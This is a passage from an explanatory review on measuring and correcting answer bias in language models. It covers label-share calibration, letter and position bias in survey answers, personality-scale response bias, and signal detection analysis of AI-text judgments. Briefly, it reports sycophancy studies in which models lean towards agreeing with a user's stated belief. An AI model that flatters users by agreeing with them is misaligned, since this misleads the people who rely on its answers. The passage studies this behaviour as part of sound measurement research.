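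If a correction makes a model give every answer equally often, the share of wrong answers is at least the TVD between the true answer distribution and the uniform distribution. For a dataset split 90 to 10, at least 40% of the answers must be wrong. For LAMA's continent questions, 72% of which have the answer "Antarctica", the minimum is 55%.

Published results may show this problem. Batch calibration reduced the accuracy of the larger PaLM 2-L model from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP. In both tests, the model judges whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing, and roughly two thirds of the examples have the same label. *Batch Calibration* doesn't attribute the losses to this imbalance, and the smaller PaLM 2-S gained on both tests, so imbalance can't be the only factor. The paper also reports a version that uses labelled examples to choose how much of the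 estimated preference to subtract. With PaLM 2-S, this raised accuracy on MRPC from 68.6% to 74.3%, compared with an average gain of one point over all 13 tasks.

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) provide a similar hint in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*. They reweighted the label probabilities of Google's FlanT5 so that each label had the same average probability, then compared the resulting accuracy with that of the best weights they could find using the correct labels. Accuracy with equal averages was within one point of the best on five tests of sentiment and inference, and 3.2 points below it on QQP.

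The general remedy is to correct towards the true label shares instead of equal ones. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) gives the formula:

corrected probability of a label ∝ model's probability × (true share of the label / model's average share of the label)

When the true shares are equal, this reduces to dividing by the model's preference, as the earlier methods do. When they are unequal, leaning towards the common label can be reasonable. For example, a text might look 60% likely to be positive if the two labels are equally common, which is odds of 3 to 2. If only 10% of texts are positive, the odds become 1.5 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.17, a probability of about 14%, so "negative" is the better answer.

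The difficulty is finding out the true shares. Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OTTER*, developed a method that gives each label a quota of texts and finds the assignment that best fits the model's scores. If the quotas allow one text per label, and a model gives the second label 60% for one text and 90% for another, the first text goes to the first label because moving it costs less. They tested the method on classification with BERT, using the true shares and then shares estimated from ten labelled examples per class:

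| Dataset | Uncorrected accuracy | With true shares | With estimated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 74.0% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 48.4% | 81.4% | 55.8% |

Correcting with a poor estimate lost most of the benefit on the second dataset, but still did better than no correction. On some image datasets with many classes, correcting with estimated shares lowered accuracy well below the uncorrected level. In simulations, Shin and colleagues found that an inaccurate target still helped when the model's original bias was severe. When the bias is mild, the error in the target can easily be larger than the bias itself.

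## Surveys and other questions without a correct answer: choosing the reference distribution

Correcting a model towards the true label shares only makes sense if the questions have true answers, and many survey questions don't, at least when a model answers them. Researchers can still compare each option's share of the model's answers with 1/k, but without a balanced answer key, they need another reason to use 1/k as the reference. The experiment's design may guarantee that an unbiased model would spread its answers evenly. A norm may call for an even spread, as when a teacher wants the correct answers in a test distributed over all the letters. In other cases, researchers assume that an even spread is neutral.

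### Letters and opinions in a census survey

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover topics such as sex, education and income, and the prompts did not describe any particular person. They recorded the probability of each option letter and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

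With the options in their original order, the models' answers depended little on the question. In the census data, answers about sex are split almost evenly, while most people answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but a given model spread its answers about equally widely on both questions.

The researchers then reordered the options and averaged the results over the orders, which gives one distribution over letters and another over answers. The design justifies a uniform reference only for the letters. Suppose a model gives "female" 70% and "male" 30% whatever the order. "Female" is option A in half of the prompts, so A receives (70% + 30%)/2 = 50%. With k answers, A would receive 1/k whichever answers the model favored, so a departure from 1/k shows that the letters or their positions affect the answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the difference between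 A's share and 1/k the *A-bias*. It was substantial in all the models and strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The A-bias was about as large in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

When the researchers also shuffled the letters, the preference for A tended to be stronger than the preference for the first option listed. They suspected that this was because "A" is a common first word in English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, an even more common first word, and small models then favoured I. Using labels with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the preference for particular letters but made the models more sensitive to the order of the options.

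After averaging over orders, the base models' answers were almost uniform on every question. This doesn't show that their opinions are balanced, because a program that always picks A would also give every answer equally often once each answer has appeared at A. A strong letter preference can also hide a real preference for an answer. Suppose a model favours A over B by 90 to 10 and one answer over the other by 80 to 20, and the two preferences multiply, as PriDe assumes. The model then picks the favoured answer 97% of the time when it is at A and 31% when it is at B, which averages to 64% instead of 80%. Nearly uniform answers are therefore unsurprising for small models with a strong A-bias, whatever they have learned. The larger base models had less A-bias and still gave nearly uniform answers, which is better evidence that the content of the options hardly affected their choices.

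The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to the human populations, was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. The uniform distribution is a useful baseline here because it contains no information about the population. Using it this way does not imply that a model should answer uniformly.

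A model whose answers are nearly uniform will also seem to represent whichever group has nearly uniform answers. If one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 90 to 10, a model that answers uniformly at random has a TVD of 0.05 from the first and 0.40 from the second. Earlier research on opinion polls had concluded that base models were most aligned with lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers were closer to uniform than those of other groups in the same category (income, ideology or religion).

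Order still matters in some newer models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the options changed the average survey answer of models based on Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), by contrast, listing an option first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points, and 82.7% of model-question pairs gave the same answer in all 33 runs. GPT-5 mini was an exception, leaning 23.3 points towards the last option in one of the follow-up formats. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, treats reordering the options as the only workable remedy for models available only through an online service that returns text.

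Reordering the options justifies a uniform reference for their positions in the list, but not for the options themselves. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models to recommend actions in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and shuffled the options on every run. In the escalation scenarios, the options were no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force and use of nuclear force. A uniform distribution would put 40% of the answers on the two nuclear options, or 25% if the researchers had merged those two into one. The models chose the nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, but it would be odd to call this shortfall a bias against nuclear weapons.

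Jensen and colleagues avoid choosing a reference distribution by comparing the models with each other. They shuffle the model names within each scenario to see how large a difference chance would produce. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, while none did in the scenarios about whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons. However, this comparison can't show which of two models is biased.

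### Personality questionnaires

Many personality tests have a built-in check on how people use the scale. A test of neuroticism includes *forward* items such as "I worry about things" and *reverse* items such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who tends to pick high numbers regardless of the item agrees with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate personality traits from response bias. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item test of five traits and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The scale has a midpoint of 3. If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward items and R the average answer to the reverse items, the estimates are

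trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A model that averages 4 on both forward and reverse items has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A model that averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items has a trait score of 4 and no bias. With forward items alone, both models would score 4 on neuroticism.

To find out what makes respondents differ from each other, Meyer and colleagues calculated the correlation ρ between F and R. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise together, and ρ is positive. Assuming that trait and bias are independent and that averaging over many items removes most of the noise,

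share of variance due to bias = (1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variance between people and 84% of the variance between models. Across the five traits, the ranges were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number for every item would lower the range for models to about 78–87%.

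An unbiased respondent can choose 5 as often as they like on forward items, as long as their answers to the reverse items match, so the reference here is not an even spread over the points of the scale. Pairing opposite items justifies this reference if the two kinds of item are equally strong opposites. If the reverse items were all slightly easier to agree with, everyone's estimated bias would shift by the same amount, but the correlation would not change. The variance shares are therefore more reliable than the estimates of each model's bias.

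The share of variance due to bias depends on how much the models differ in the trait, so a large share does not necessarily mean a large bias. If all models had almost the same personality, even small differences in bias would account for most of the variance. The models' trait scores did lie close together, near the midpoint, but the bias was not small. Its average size in the ten proprietary models was about half that in the open-weight models, but more than twice that of the average person. A general tendency to agree does not explain the bias, because some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

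The same bias can make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Across 29 personality and risk-taking measures, the more reverse items a measure had, the less consistent the models' answers were across its items (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). Much of the apparent consistency on measures with few reverse items therefore came from how the models used the scale.

### Where models put the correct answer

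When a model writes a multiple-choice question, nothing about the subject determines which letter the correct answer should have. The argument for a uniform distribution is that people shouldn't be able to score well by guessing certain letters, as they can when correct answers cluster at those letters.

In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, ten language models wrote questions on five school subjects, and all ten distributed the correct answers unevenly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the chi-square statistic was 507.93 on about 1,000 questions, compared with an average of 3 for random placement. Its TVD was 0.33. It favoured B and C, which at that TVD would together hold about 83% of the correct answers. Someone who always chose the more common of these two letters would score at least 41% without reading the questions.

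The original prompt did not ask for an even distribution. When the researchers asked for one, the models generally distributed the answers more evenly, and Gemini 3 Pro's bias almost disappeared for questions about news articles and pictures. Smaller models improved less. The uneven placement therefore fails to meet a reasonable standard that the prompt had left unstated, but it does not imply that any question has a wrong answer.

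### A "neutral" 50%

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) use 50% as a reference in two tests in *Confirming Our Biases?*, but have a good reason to in only one. They told six models what a user believed and asked a yes-or-no question about it. In some prompts they asked for reasons that supported the belief, and in others for reasons that challenged it. They paired each supporting prompt with a challenging one that had the same question. A model that ignores the instructions gives the same answer to both prompts, so it follows the instruction in exactly one of them, a rate of 50%. The actual rates of 59% to 84% are therefore good evidence that the instructions had an effect.

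The other test concerns replies that commit to neither "yes" nor "no". Adas and colleagues compare the share of such replies, which was between 0% and 11%, with a "neutral reference level" of 50%. Nothing in the design makes 50% neutral. The prompts asked for "yes" or "no", so a model that follows instructions should almost never give a non-committal reply. Even an equal split among "yes", "no" and neither would give 33%. We can therefore learn little about the models from a significant difference from 50%.

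Non-committal replies also lower the correct reference for the first kind of test. If they make up 10% of the total, a model that ignores the prompt obeys in 45% of cases, not 50%. This matters for Gemini 3 Pro's results on prompts that stated the user's belief without asking for support or a challenge. Each belief also appeared in its opposite form, so a model that ignored it would agree and disagree equally often. Gemini's replies agreed with the user 50.3% of the time, disagreed 42.1% of the time and took no side in the other 7.6%. Comparing the agreement rate with 50% shows no sign of a lean (p = 0.455), but among the replies that took a side, 54.4% agreed with the user. The p-value for that result is about 0.01 if all the replies are independent, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because the replies include ten repetitions of each prompt.

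### Guessing what is common

When a question does have a correct answer, a uniform reference can treat a sensible guess as bias. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, give the example of dental assistants in the United States, 92% of whom are women. If a model has to choose "he" or "she" for a dental assistant with no other information, and always answers "she", it is right 92% of the time. On a balanced test with as many men as women, the same strategy is right only 50% of the time, and the predicted-answer distribution has the largest possible lean.

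This argument applies only when the model has no information about the subject and its guesses follow frequencies in the world, not just those in its training text. BERT's answer of "Christian" for Albanians meets neither condition, because the name of the group is itself strong evidence.

The common guess can also be unfair to members of less common groups. Here are three ways of guessing for dental assistants:

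| Guess | Right overall | Right for women | Right for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "she" | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| "She" 92% of the time, at random | 85% | 92% | 8% |
| "She" 50% of the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The most accurate strategy misdescribes every male dental assistant. If many systems use the same strategy, their errors will keep affecting the same people. Whether the higher overall accuracy justifies these errors depends on the use. In many cases, the model could avoid guessing by asking or using neutral wording.

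The second strategy matches the real distribution exactly but is less accurate than always guessing "she". A real-world reference is therefore a poor measure of how well a model guesses. It is more suitable when a model has to portray a whole group, such as by inventing 100 dental assistants for a training exercise. Models may fail at this even if they have learned the right proportions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models could state a group's likely distribution of opinions but often failed to reproduce it when they generated individual answers.

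### One set of answers, three references

Suppose a model writes "she" for 80% of dental assistants and "he" for 20%, on a test in which 70% of the people are women:

| Reference | Women | Men | TVD of the model's answers | Direction of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 50% | 0.30 | Towards "she" |
| Real world | 92% | 8% | 0.12 | Towards "he" |
| Answer key | 70% | 30% | 0.10 | Towards "she" |

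The same answers lean towards women or men depending on the reference. The uniform reference is appropriate if the aim is to portray men and women equally often, and the real-world reference if the aim is to reflect the profession as it is. Only the comparison with the answer key proves that the model made errors, and it shows that at least 10% of the answers are wrong.

In a balanced test, each answer is correct equally often, so the answer key has the same distribution as the uniform reference. Test designers can deliberately make a test more balanced than its source. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that GAP, a dataset for testing whether models can work out whom a pronoun refers to, has far more even numbers of male and female pronouns than the Wikipedia biographies used for comparison.

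Shrestha and Srinivasan found that the choice of reference can reverse a conclusion about real models. They measured how strongly models associated 225 professions with men and women, then compared the results with an even split and with US labour statistics. BERT and two related models were biased by both standards. The Llama and Qwen chat models showed no bias relative to an even split but a notable bias relative to the labour statistics.

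### Sensitivity and criterion

None of the three references shows whether a model can tell the cases apart. *Signal detection theory* measures this ability separately from the tendency to favour an answer. Suppose a model must decide whether an AI wrote each text in a set. Each text provides some evidence of AI authorship, and the model answers "AI" if that evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the average evidence from AI texts and from human texts, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, or c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between these averages.

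*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of AI texts that the model labels "AI", and F is the share of human texts that it labels "AI". The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) = 1. If H is 84% and F is 50%, the sensitivity d′ is 1 and the criterion c is −0.5. Moving the threshold to the midpoint, where c is 0, would change H to 69% and F to 31% but leave d′ at 1. A negative criterion raises the number of "AI" answers for both kinds of text, as the memory model in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with "yes" answers for old and new items. Calibration that subtracts a constant preference moves the criterion and leaves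 sensitivity unchanged.

The same criterion produces a smaller lean when sensitivity is higher. On a balanced test, a criterion of −0.5 gives a TVD of 0.17 if d′ is 1 and 0.07 if d′ is 3.

The theory also makes the base-rate argument more exact. If 20% of texts are by AI and d′ is 1, the most accurate threshold is ln(80/20)/d′ = 1.39 above the midpoint. Compared with a threshold at the midpoint, it gives these results:

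| | Threshold at the midpoint | Threshold suited to 20% AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when 20% of texts are by AI | 69% | 81% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 69% | 58% |
| "AI" answers when 20% of texts are by AI | 39% | 6% |
| "AI" answers on a balanced test | 50% | 11% |

A model that has adapted well to a world with few AI texts therefore loses 11 percentage points of accuracy on the balanced test and appears strongly biased. Its answers do not match the real-world distribution either. It answers "AI" for only 6% of texts when the true share is 20%, because weak evidence rarely outweighs the base rate.

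*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models change their criterion when a prompt states the base rate. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by humans or AI. Each prompt said that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could not move.

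Sensitivity should have stayed the same, but it changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In 28 comparisons, the change was larger than sampling error would easily explain. The theory worked better in the 14 comparisons where none of the prompts made the model almost always answer "AI" or almost always answer "human". The criterion changed reliably in all 14, while sensitivity changed reliably in only three.

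Laubrock also compared the changes with those of an ideal observer that takes the stated share at face value. Raising the share from 20% to 80% raises the odds of an AI text from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so the log-odds for every text should rise by ln 16 = 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted, and their log-odds rose by 3.67 to 10.93. This is partly because the post-trained models' log-odds are more extreme in general, in response to the texts as well as the base rate.

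Sensitivity and criterion can be hard to separate in other settings too. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changes only the criterion. In three models, raising it changed both the criterion and the measured sensitivity, partly because temperature also changes which answer the model gives. The evidence for correct and incorrect answers also had unequal spreads, but the simple formulas for d′ and c assume equal spreads.

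One practical response to the base-rate argument is to tell the model that every answer in the test is correct equally often. If the model still favors one answer, that preference is harder to explain as a sensible guess about the world. Laubrock's results suggest trying several wordings of this statement. Putting the share of human texts before the share of AI texts reduced the average increase in the log-odds of the post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61.
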